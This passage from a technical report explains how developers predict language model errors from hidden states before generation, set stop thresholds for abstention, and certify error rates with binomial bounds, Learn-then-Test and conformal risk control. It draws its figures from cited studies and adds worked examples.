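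The developer first runs a set of training prompts through the language model and saves the hidden state at the last position of each prompt, usually from several layers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), this gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question.

Each prompt also needs a label. To train a predictor of correctness, the developer has the model answer every training question and records whether each answer was right. For trivia, the developer compares the answer with a reference. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) labels each programming task by whether the model's first attempt passed the unit tests. For a predictor of answerability, the benchmark's creators supply the labels, so the model doesn't have to answer the questions.

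The predictor itself is often very simple. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states of the questions a model answered correctly and, separately, of those it answered wrongly. If w is the first average minus the second, and μ is the midpoint between them, the score of a new hidden state h is

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖.

With averages of (4, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones, w is (4, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A question at (3, 5) scores 1, which puts it on the side of the right answers. Flipping the sign turns this into a stop score. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which can overfit when it has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* therefore compresses each vector to 16 numbers first.

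The developer also has to choose a layer, preferably using questions reserved for that purpose. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions and tried every second layer in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and every fourth in larger ones. Early layers did poorly, and the best layer was typically between the middle and the end. Having little data can lead to a poor choice. Wagner compared three depths in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that had answered only a few dozen questions correctly. His selection procedure gave an AUROC of 0.64 for correctness, the same as the shallowest depth, while the deepest reached 0.74.

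A probe may also rely on information that is available without access to the model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether code will pass its tests. The paper therefore removes the part of each hidden-state entry that length predicts linearly, and compares the resulting probe with a classifier that uses only length.

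The approach goes back to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which a model estimates before proposing one. In 2023, Aviv Slobodkin and colleagues found that hidden states encode whether a question is answerable even when the model confidently answers an unanswerable one. Semantic entropy probes, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues described in 2024, are instead trained to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state, so the system samples several answers per question only during training.

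### Right or wrong, from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia questions, and tested them on other kinds of questions. They compared the probes with each model's stated confidence and with classifiers trained on embeddings of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows how far the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the best alternative, in points out of 100.

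| Test questions | Probe's lead |
|---|---|
| Birth years of notable people | 10 to 22 |
| Countries of cities | 5 to 18 |
| Olympic gold medals | 4 to 15 |
| Simple sums | 28 to 39 |

On trivia, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe, so a developer with many labelled prompts similar to those the service will receive may not gain much from using hidden states. Hidden states had an advantage when the questions differed from the training questions. But no method predicted success well on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, where the probe stayed close to chance however much trivia it had trained on.

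The probes performed well when trained on only 160 labelled questions, and training on 2,560 gave the same results as training on the full set of 48,540. Some models sometimes replied "I don't know" without being told that they could, and those replies were associated with low scores.

Long reasoning seems to make the outcome harder to predict with a linear probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting. A linear probe predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network using the same kind of activations reached 0.76. With standard decoding, the network had little or no advantage over the linear probe.

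A predictor can also wait for some of the reasoning, although it then no longer stops the model before generation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe that reads hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and those tokens. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the difference is uncertain (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). According to the paper, a fine-tuned language model also extracts more from the text than this word-based classifier does.

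### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner's classifiers for correctness and answerability used questions from SelfAware, with 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions for each model except one, which had 120 of each. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. In the AUROC table below, "output" refers to the classifiers trained on answer confidence, and "hidden state" refers to those that need only the prompt.

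| Task and source | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, output | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Correctness, hidden state | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Answerability, output | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Answerability, hidden state | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For the three larger models, the hidden state before generation predicted correctness at least as well as the confidence of the finished answer did. But the samples are small, and the 95% intervals for Llama overlap, at 0.79 to 0.94 for the hidden state and 0.74 to 0.92 for the output.

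The average scores show why one threshold isn't enough. These are for Gemma 2B, in standardised units:

| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

A threshold on confidence treats wrong answers and unanswerable questions nearly alike. If it is low enough to keep most correct answers, many unanswerable questions also pass. A threshold on answerability blocks unanswerable questions but hardly any wrong answers.

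The second row could just reflect the labels, because right and wrong answers both count as "answerable" in training. Wagner therefore trained another classifier without the questions the model got wrong. This classifier still separated those questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem, because the words alone give an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware. To find out what the hidden state adds, Wagner tested the Gemma probe on factual questions about real and invented countries. These have little in common with SelfAware's philosophical questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Wagner ran these tests on only one model.

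Wagner's version of P(IK) requires no training. It asks the model whether it can answer correctly and measures the probability of "yes", much like Chen and colleagues' P(Yes). On SelfAware, this method detected answerability with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

### Questions with false premises

"Why do humans use only 10% of their brains?" looks like an ordinary question, but its premise is false. Wagner's Reddit questions come from the CREPE benchmark, where about a quarter have this problem. He tested 500 questions with a false premise and 500 sound ones, with these results across the five models:

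| Signal | Needs only the prompt? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on answer confidence | no | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer | yes | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | yes | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question | yes | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, trained on SelfAware | yes | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden state, logistic regression | yes | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference of averages | yes | 0.74–0.78 |

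The hidden state now predicts much better than the words do, so it contains some information about the premise itself. But the AUROC is still below 0.8, so a threshold that blocks most false-premise questions also blocks many sound ones. Wagner set a threshold meant to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions and certified that limit for four of the five models. On new questions, those four models answered only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

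Asking the model to check a question's premise is milder than refusing to answer. Wagner tested an instruction to point out any false assumption on 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. Without the instruction, Llama 8B challenged none of the false premises. With it, the model challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound questions, for example by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspect, and the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When the same number of questions were chosen at random, it challenged 26% and 20%.

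Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but the gain calculated from his figures is smaller. If half the questions have a false premise, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rises from 56% to 75%. At CREPE's natural rate, where one question in four has a false premise, it rises from about 30% to 50%. The model's correction may also be wrong. When the instruction was added to every question, an automatic comparison with the benchmark's corrections confirmed a correct challenge on only 47% of false-premise questions for Llama and 61% for Qwen 7B.

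A model can also recognise a problem with a question and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested open and closed frontier models on questions that lacked a necessary fact in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, and the models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of them. Reinforcement learning raised the abstention rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model from 21.1% to 63.6%. The trained model recognised in its reasoning that information was missing in 77.8% of cases, so it sometimes answered anyway. Gu and colleagues closed most of this gap by training models to write whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. Because the model has to generate this verdict, it comes later than a pre-generation stop. An external threshold avoids the gap because the system acts on the score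 instead of leaving the decision to the model.

### Two thresholds with separate budgets

Since each score misses one kind of error, Wagner combines them. The system gives an answer only if

answerability ≥ τ_A and answer confidence ≥ τ_C.

Only the first test can run before generation, because the second needs the finished answer. A developer could replace the second test with the hidden-state classifier for correctness, which did well in the larger models, but the results below use answer confidence.

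The system may let through at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions the model gets wrong. Within those limits, the aim is to keep as many right answers as possible. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions, used exact binomial bounds on a second set to certify both limits with 90% confidence, and measured the share of right answers kept on a third. He compared this policy with three others, including one that learns to combine the two scores into a single score. Each cell below gives the share of right answers kept, and a tick means the policy passed certification on both limits.

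| Model | Right answers in the test set | Two thresholds | Merged score | Confidence alone | Answerability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8 | 0.62 | 0.88 ✓ | 0.12 ✓ | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3B | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 7B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 ✓ | 0.55 ✓ |
| Llama 8B | 16 | 0.75 ✓ | 0.81 ✓ | 0.31 ✓ | 0.44 ✓ |
| Qwen 14B | 17 | 0.47 ✓ | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 ✓ |

The main result is that, for Llama 8B, two thresholds kept 12 of 16 right answers (0.75), while a single confidence threshold kept 5 (0.31). The merged score kept 13, but two thresholds let an operator limit and report each kind of error separately.

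The two-threshold policy failed certification on three of the five models. Qwen 3B failed under every policy because the system had answered one unanswerable question out of 28, which put the upper bound at 16%, just over the limit. On Qwen 7B, the two-threshold policy kept all 11 right answers but also let through 9 of the 22 wrong ones in the certification set. Wagner writes that the two-threshold policy was the only one to pass on Qwen 14B, but his table shows that answerability alone also passed. The answerability policy needs only the prompt, and on Qwen 7B it kept more right answers than any other certified policy.

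Wagner also repeated the whole procedure on 100 random divisions of the data for each of the four smaller models. Llama 8B obtained a certificate in 68 of them, and the others in 18 to 32. When a certificate was issued, the limit on unanswerable questions always held on the test questions, and the limit on wrong answers was exceeded at most once in 18 certificates. Llama kept 0.59 of its right answers on average (standard deviation 0.16), so the reported 0.75 came from a fairly lucky division.

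The 50% budget is also very loose. Suppose a model would answer 42 of 100 answerable questions correctly, as Llama did. A policy that keeps three quarters of the right answers and lets through half of the wrong ones would give about 32 right answers and 29 wrong ones. Wagner also tried budgets of 20% and 30%, but the two-threshold policy met neither on any model. Each certification set had only 18 to 23 wrong answers, which makes a strict budget hard to certify even for a good score.

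### Predicting a score instead of a label

Collecting correctness labels can be costly. Zhu, Liu and Zhu avoid this by training a predictor, *MetaUE*, to imitate another uncertainty score, *Logit Magnitude*. MetaUE needs only the prompt, whereas Logit Magnitude requires the model to generate at least part of an answer.

For each generated token, Logit Magnitude takes the K largest logits and adds up the positive ones:

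u_t = Σ max(ℓ_k, 0), for k from 1 to K.

Zhu and colleagues call this an L2 norm, which would be the square root of the sum of squares, but their printed formula appears to be a plain sum. The score for the answer is the average of its M highest token scores. Generation can stop early if no new token enters the top M for a set number of steps. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts, stopping early cut the average length from 19.4 tokens to 16.3 and lowered the AUROC only from 0.793 to 0.791. Stopping much earlier, after the first tenth of the answer, gave an AUROC of at most 0.61.

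A high Logit Magnitude counts as a sign that the answer is wrong, whereas energy treats large logits as a sign that the input is familiar. Two of the earlier examples show the conflict:

| Logits | Maximum probability | Energy | Logit Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 8) | 0.787 | −10.24 | 26 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 0.787 | −4.24 | 8 |

Energy gives more reason to stop on the second set, and Logit Magnitude on the first. An L2 norm wouldn't change this, since it would be 15.1 for the first set and 4.9 for the second. The sign is intentional, since Zhu and colleagues define AUROC so that wrong answers should have higher scores, and their plots for Gemma and Qwen on medical records show larger logits in the worst tenth of answers than in the best.

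The argument for Logit Magnitude is that tokens with strong positive logits have a large influence on the answer, so their reliability matters most. This is a reason to look at those tokens, but it doesn't explain why they would be wrong more often. One possible reason is that the score adds the runners-up's logits to the top one. If the top logit stays at 10 and the other two each rise from 2 to 8, Logit Magnitude goes from 14 to 26 while the maximum probability falls from 0.999 to 0.787. In that case, a high score reflects competition between tokens, which is a plausible sign of error. Energy is also meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, while Logit Magnitude is meant to detect wrong answers, so their opposite signs could both be right. A developer who borrows a logit score should first check its direction on labelled examples.

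MetaUE passes the prompt through a separate, frozen embedding model with 2 billion parameters, and a small neural network predicts Logit Magnitude from the resulting embedding. It doesn't use the hidden states of the model that will answer. Logit Magnitude worked best among the label-free training targets Zhu and colleagues tried, but training on correctness labels worked better.

They tested both methods on CoQA, on NewsQA (questions about news articles) and on emrQA (questions about clinical records). Each cell gives the AUROC for Logit Magnitude on the full answer, then for MetaUE.

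| Model | CoQA | NewsQA | emrQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B | 0.733 / 0.709 | 0.704 / 0.617 | 0.775 / 0.719 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.830 / 0.794 | 0.755 / 0.714 | 0.731 / 0.696 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.855 / 0.807 | 0.759 / 0.717 | 0.761 / 0.717 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.793 / 0.724 | 0.751 / 0.717 | 0.775 / 0.733 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.791 / 0.701 | 0.753 / 0.679 | 0.733 / 0.710 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.857 / 0.765 | 0.722 / 0.686 | 0.720 / 0.702 |
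| Llama 3 3B | 0.731 / 0.656 | 0.727 / 0.577 | 0.655 / 0.609 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.756 / 0.679 | 0.739 / 0.582 | 0.651 / 0.643 |

(For Gemma 4 4B on emrQA, the paper's main results list 0.733 for MetaUE, which duplicates Qwen's entry. Its other results give 0.719.)

MetaUE does worse than Logit Magnitude in every cell, usually by less than 0.1. The labels used for these figures are crude, since an answer counts as correct if it scores above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference. "No history of diabetes" would count as matching "history of diabetes", which is a serious weakness on clinical records.

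Logit Magnitude did poorly on clinical records with Llama 3, where the logits of good and bad answers were almost the same size. Zhu and colleagues think training on human feedback made Llama's probabilities too sharp for right and wrong answers alike. But self-certainty, a score based on how far the token probabilities are from uniform, still reached 0.725 and 0.742 on the same two models, so the probabilities must have kept some useful information. The problem may instead be the overall level of the logits, which training doesn't constrain.

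### Moving a predictor to new data or another model

Zhu and colleagues also applied MetaUE to datasets it had not trained on. These are the AUROCs for Qwen 3.5 4B:

| Trained on | CoQA | NewsQA | emrQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.618 |
| NewsQA | 0.719 | 0.717 | 0.545 |
| emrQA | 0.584 | 0.636 | 0.733 |

The predictor works almost as well when it is trained on one of the two general datasets and tested on the other, but it loses most of its predictive value when it is trained on news and tested on clinical records. With Gemma 4 4B, all four transfers to or from clinical records scored between 0.56 and 0.60.

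Switching the language model reduced performance less. A predictor trained on Gemma's scores reached 0.719, 0.705 and 0.723 on Qwen's answers to the three datasets, at most 0.012 below the predictor trained for Qwen. On NewsQA, it predicted Qwen's errors much better than Gemma's own (0.705 against 0.617). MetaUE therefore seems to learn mainly which questions are hard for both models. But a predictor trained on Qwen's scores did 0.03 to 0.06 worse on Gemma than Gemma's own predictor, so some of what it learns is specific to the model.

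## Setting the threshold

A stop score only ranks prompts, so the developer has to choose the score at which the system stops. A sensible choice depends on what the service most needs to limit.

### A percentile of ordinary prompts

The easiest quantity to limit is the false-stop rate, because this takes only examples of prompts that deserve an answer. The developer computes the stop scores of n such prompts, sorts them from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position

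⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where α is the acceptable false-stop rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The system stops every prompt that scores above the threshold. With 999 ordinary prompts and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score.

This works for any distribution of scores. If a new ordinary prompt comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, and only 10 of those are above the threshold. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 prompts, because with fewer the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999.

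The 1% false-stop rate is an average over all the sets of 999 prompts that the developer might have collected. The true rate varies with the set used to choose the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points in this example. The method also doesn't estimate the rate of missed stops, because the developer used no bad prompts.

### When bad prompts are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, and 1% of them are bad. A system that stops 80% of bad prompts and 5% of good ones will stop 8,000 of the 10,000 bad prompts and 49,500 of the 990,000 good ones, so only about 14% of the prompts it stops are bad.

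For half the stops to be right, the system can block no more than 8,000 good prompts, which is a false-stop rate of 0.81%. In general, if a share π of prompts is bad and the system detects a share d of those, the false-stop rate has to be

d × π / (1 − π).

The false alarm rate has to be 0.09% for nine stops in ten to be right. This figure assumes that detection stays at 80%, but raising the threshold to avoid false stops also lowers detection, so the developer needs a better score as well as a higher threshold. With MULI's 81% detection rate at 1% false alarms, the system would make 8,122 right stops and 9,900 wrong ones.

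A system can be worth using even when most of the prompts it blocks are good. The system with the 5% false-stop rate blocks 6.2 good prompts for each bad one it catches, so it does more good than harm if answering a bad prompt is more than 6.2 times as harmful as blocking a good one.

### Weighing errors against stops

Chow's analysis of rejection starts from such costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a stop earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the probability of a right answer is p, the expected score for answering is

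p − c(1 − p).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and stopping scores 0. If the probability of a correct answer is p, the expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 2, the system should answer only if p exceeds 2/3. If stopping also loses s points, perhaps because a person must then handle the question, the threshold drops to (c − s)/(1 + c). With c = 2 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 1/2.

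*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same rule in reverse. It proposes that benchmarks tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and that they deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares p with a fixed number. Plaut and colleagues showed that a chat model may assign more than 0.95 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. With c = 2, the system would give all those answers and lose an average of 0.2 points on each. The developer can correct the probabilities with labelled questions. If 120 of 200 answers with a raw probability near 0.95 are right, the system treats 0.95 as 0.60 and stops. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's 2023 plots for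 GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. A model's chat version is therefore likely to need this correction.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether a developer can state the rule in the prompt and leave the decision to the model. In the open models tested, abstention barely depended on the stated threshold. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the four final models would have scored higher at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 by declining every question, and none of them declined detectably more often at 0.9 than at 0.75. The wording of the prompt affected abstention more than the threshold did. In one comparison at 0.75, stating the rule as point penalties led to 24% abstention, while a line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold led to 55%.

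An external threshold worked better. A threshold of t = 0.5 on recalibrated P(True) kept answers to 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right. P(True) can't stop a model before it answers, because it is computed from the answer, but a developer can recalibrate a score computed from the prompt alone in the same way.

### Choosing a point on the risk-coverage curve

It is often hard to put a number on c. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is difficult to say what an error or a handover costs. They prefer to work with the *risk-coverage curve*, which shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. The ten invented prompts from the start of the report give this curve:

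| Prompts answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 33% | 29% | 38% | 33% | 40% |

If staff can handle half of the prompts, the system can answer the other five and get 20% of them wrong. If the service can't accept a risk above 10%, the system can answer only two. The curve also helps to choose between scores. At 60% coverage on ImageNet photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv found an error rate of 10% with maximum softmax probability and more than 20% with a score based on repeated, randomly perturbed runs of the network.

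A developer who knows the penalty for a wrong answer, c, can use the curve to choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities. With c = 1.5, the total score on the ten prompts is highest when the system answers five of them (4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points). With c = 3, it is highest when the system answers two. Plaut and colleagues chose their thresholds this way, using 20 labelled questions.

The weakness is that the developer picks a threshold because it performs well on the labelled prompts, and some of that performance is luck. A system that answers two prompts and gets both right has a measured risk of 0%, but a system that is wrong half the time would get the same result one time in four.

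### The exact binomial bound

A certificate replaces the measured risk with an upper limit that allows for luck. Suppose the developer fixes a threshold in advance, and the system answers n of the calibration prompts. If the true selective risk is R, each answer is wrong with probability R, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The chance of seeing no errors at all is

(1 − R)ⁿ.

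If the risk R is 5%, the chance that all n = 59 answers are right is 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%, and a higher risk makes it smaller. A developer who certifies "below 5%" only when all 59 are right will therefore issue a false certificate at most 4.85% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. With 58 answers the chance is 5.1%, just above the 5% allowed.

If there are k errors, the bound is the value b for which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

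Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, for j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, and 1 − δ is the confidence. A true risk above b would produce so few errors less than δ of the time. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, the required numbers of answers are:

| Errors | Answers needed | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
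| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |

Only prompts that the system answers count towards these totals, so at 40% coverage the developer needs about 150 labelled prompts to get 59 answers. A stricter limit of 1% requires 299 answers without an error. Even if the system answered all 20 of Plaut's questions correctly, the developer could only certify a risk below 14%.

Simpler formulas exist, but they need more data to give the same bound. *Hoeffding's inequality* adds √(log(1/δ)/2n) to the measured error rate. For 59 answers, all of them right, it gives a bound of 16%, while the exact calculation gives 4.95%. Hoeffding's formula needs 600 answers, all right, to give a bound of 5%.

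The exact bound also applies to a pre-generation stop, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the score comes from. The developer lets the model answer the calibration prompts once, labels the answers, and after that needs only the prompt's score.

### Trying many thresholds

The developer doesn't know in advance which threshold will pass, so they try several. Suppose there are 20 candidates, all with a true risk slightly above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The tests share prompts, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

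The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each is tested at 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the minimum number of right answers for a 5% limit from 59 to 117. With 1,000 candidates, the minimum is 194. Geifman and El-Yaniv run fewer tests by halving the remaining range of thresholds at each step of the search. With 5,000 calibration images, the search takes only 13 steps, so they divide δ by 13. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they asked for a risk of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. The network's error rate on all images was about 6.5%. With the chosen threshold, it answered 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

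Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn threshold selection into a general testing procedure. For each candidate threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit by computing the probability of as few errors as observed, or fewer, if the risk were exactly at the limit. A candidate passes if this probability is small enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the candidates that pass keep the risk within the limit, so the developer can pick the one with the highest coverage on the same data without further correction.

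Learn-then-Test can use Bonferroni, but testing thresholds in a fixed order is often more powerful. The developer starts with a strict threshold, moves to looser ones, and stops at the first that fails its test. Each test can use the full δ. A threshold whose true risk is too high can be certified only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test by luck, and the chance of that is at most δ.

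The developer has to set the order for testing thresholds without looking at the calibration data. The starting point matters too, because a very strict threshold accepts too few answers to pass the test. Ten right answers out of ten certify only a risk below 26%, so a search that began there with a 5% limit would end at once. In an ImageNet test with a 15% limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

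### Applying the tests to language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies this kind of test to question answering. Its method, confidence-interval-based calibration (CIC), fixes K candidate thresholds in advance and computes an upper bound on the selective risk at each, using δ/K instead of δ. It then chooses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

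They tested seven older open models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on TriviaQA. The score was semantic entropy from ten sampled answers, so the decision came after generation. They divided the data at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, which got 21.2% of all the questions wrong:

| Risk limit | Bound | Error rate among answers | Questions answered | Splits with no valid threshold |
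|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hoeffding | 2.4% | 34.5% | 89 of 100 |
| 5% | exact binomial | 4.3% | 57.2% | 0 of 100 |
| 10% | Hoeffding | 7.9% | 72.0% | 0 of 100 |
| 10% | exact binomial | 9.2% | 76.6% | 0 of 100 |

The exact bound is a better choice than Hoeffding's. On TriviaQA with a 5% limit, Hoeffding's bound gave no valid threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

The algorithm that Dong and Shinnou give differs from the one their theorem covers. It tests every calibration score as a threshold, each at the full δ, and keeps the loosest one that passes. They describe this as testing in a fixed order, but the algorithm continues after a failure, so the argument for using the full δ doesn't apply. They acknowledge that the exact guarantee is cleanest for thresholds fixed in advance. A developer who wants the guarantee should fix the thresholds in advance.

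A certificate is easy to misread. A 90% guarantee means that at most 10% of all runs produce a false certificate, counting the runs that produce none. If only 14 of 100 runs produce a certificate, 9 of those 14 can be false without breaking the guarantee, so certificates deserve less trust when they are rare. For Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA with a 5% limit, the exact bound found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%.

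### Limiting the average loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee that is weaker but takes less data. The developer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each prompt, which must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. For a stop, the loss can be 1 if the system answers and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The developer then picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

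(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 covers the worst case, in which the system answers the next prompt wrongly. With 999 calibration prompts and α = 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers on the calibration set.

This controls the expected loss, averaged over both calibration sets and new prompts. Suppose the limit is 5%, and half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with a loss of 3% and the other half to one with 7%. The average is 5%, so the guarantee holds. Learn-then-Test's guarantee would not hold at any confidence level above 50%, because half of the thresholds exceed the limit.

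The loss in the example also counts wrong answers as a share of all prompts, including those the system stopped. A system that answers 20% of prompts and gets a quarter of those answers wrong therefore meets the 5% limit. Most users would care more about the share of given answers that are wrong, which is the selective risk. But selective risk doesn't meet the condition on the loss, because a stricter threshold can raise it. In the table of ten prompts, going from five answers to three raises it from 20% to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

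*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk, the error rate among answers. A right answer counts as 0, a wrong one as 1 and a stop as α, the highest error rate allowed, so the average is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The guarantee loosens by an amount that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration example is removed. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction for this loosening was only 0.006, and applying it raised accuracy from slightly below the target to slightly above. Learn-then-Test was much more conservative and answered less often than necessary. The correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work.

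### Conformal abstention

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from the percentile method but apply it to all the calibration questions, good and bad. This fixes the share of questions the system answers. They then use Bayes' rule to bound the share of those answers that are right:

share right ≥ (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered.

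(The full formula adds 1/(n + 1) to the denominator.) If the model is right on half the questions, and the system answers half of all questions and keeps 80% of the right answers, then at least 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 80% of the answers it gives are right. A better score raises this figure by keeping more of the right answers while answering the same share of questions.

One score estimates whether the model's stored knowledge shaped the answer. At each generated token, it measures how much the MLPs contribute to the hidden state, how far they rotate it, and how closely the result aligns with the hidden states of earlier right and wrong answers. A trained calibrator combines these signals with the token probabilities. On six benchmarks with Gemma 3 4B, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. With conformal abstention, an average of 75.0% of the answers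 given were right, the highest of the methods compared.

That still leaves one answer in four wrong, and the score needs the finished response, so only the threshold method can be used to stop a model before it generates. The bound on correctness is also less firm than the fixed share of answers, because Xu and colleagues treat the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the two typically differ by about 5 percentage points. However, when they tested the bound with perplexity as the score, the measured share of right answers stayed above it at a wide range of thresholds.

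### What a certificate promises

All these guarantees apply to averages over prompts, so a certified risk of 5% doesn't mean that each answer has a 95% chance of being right. If 90% of prompts are trivia questions with a 1% error rate and 10% are tax questions with a 41% error rate, the overall risk is 5%, but a user who asks only about tax gets a wrong answer about two times in five.

The guarantees also require new prompts to resemble the calibration set. The conformal methods assume *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration prompts and the new one is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them together. The binomial bound assumes independent prompts from the same source. Fifty-nine correct answers about geography therefore give no guarantee for questions about contracts. (The section on failure rates covers what happens when the prompts change.) The model and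 its sampling method must also stay the same, so an update to the model requires a new certificate.

### Combining two scores

A developer may want one score to detect unfamiliar prompts and another to predict wrong answers. If the system blocks a prompt when either score crosses its threshold, two thresholds that each block 5% of good prompts will together block between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the blocked prompts overlap. Setting each threshold to block 2.5% of good prompts keeps the total within 5%.

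Merging the scores into one avoids this problem but gives up the separate limits of Wagner's two-budget policy. Learn-then-Test can certify a pair of thresholds together. It tests each pair against both limits, and the weaker result determines whether the pair is certified.

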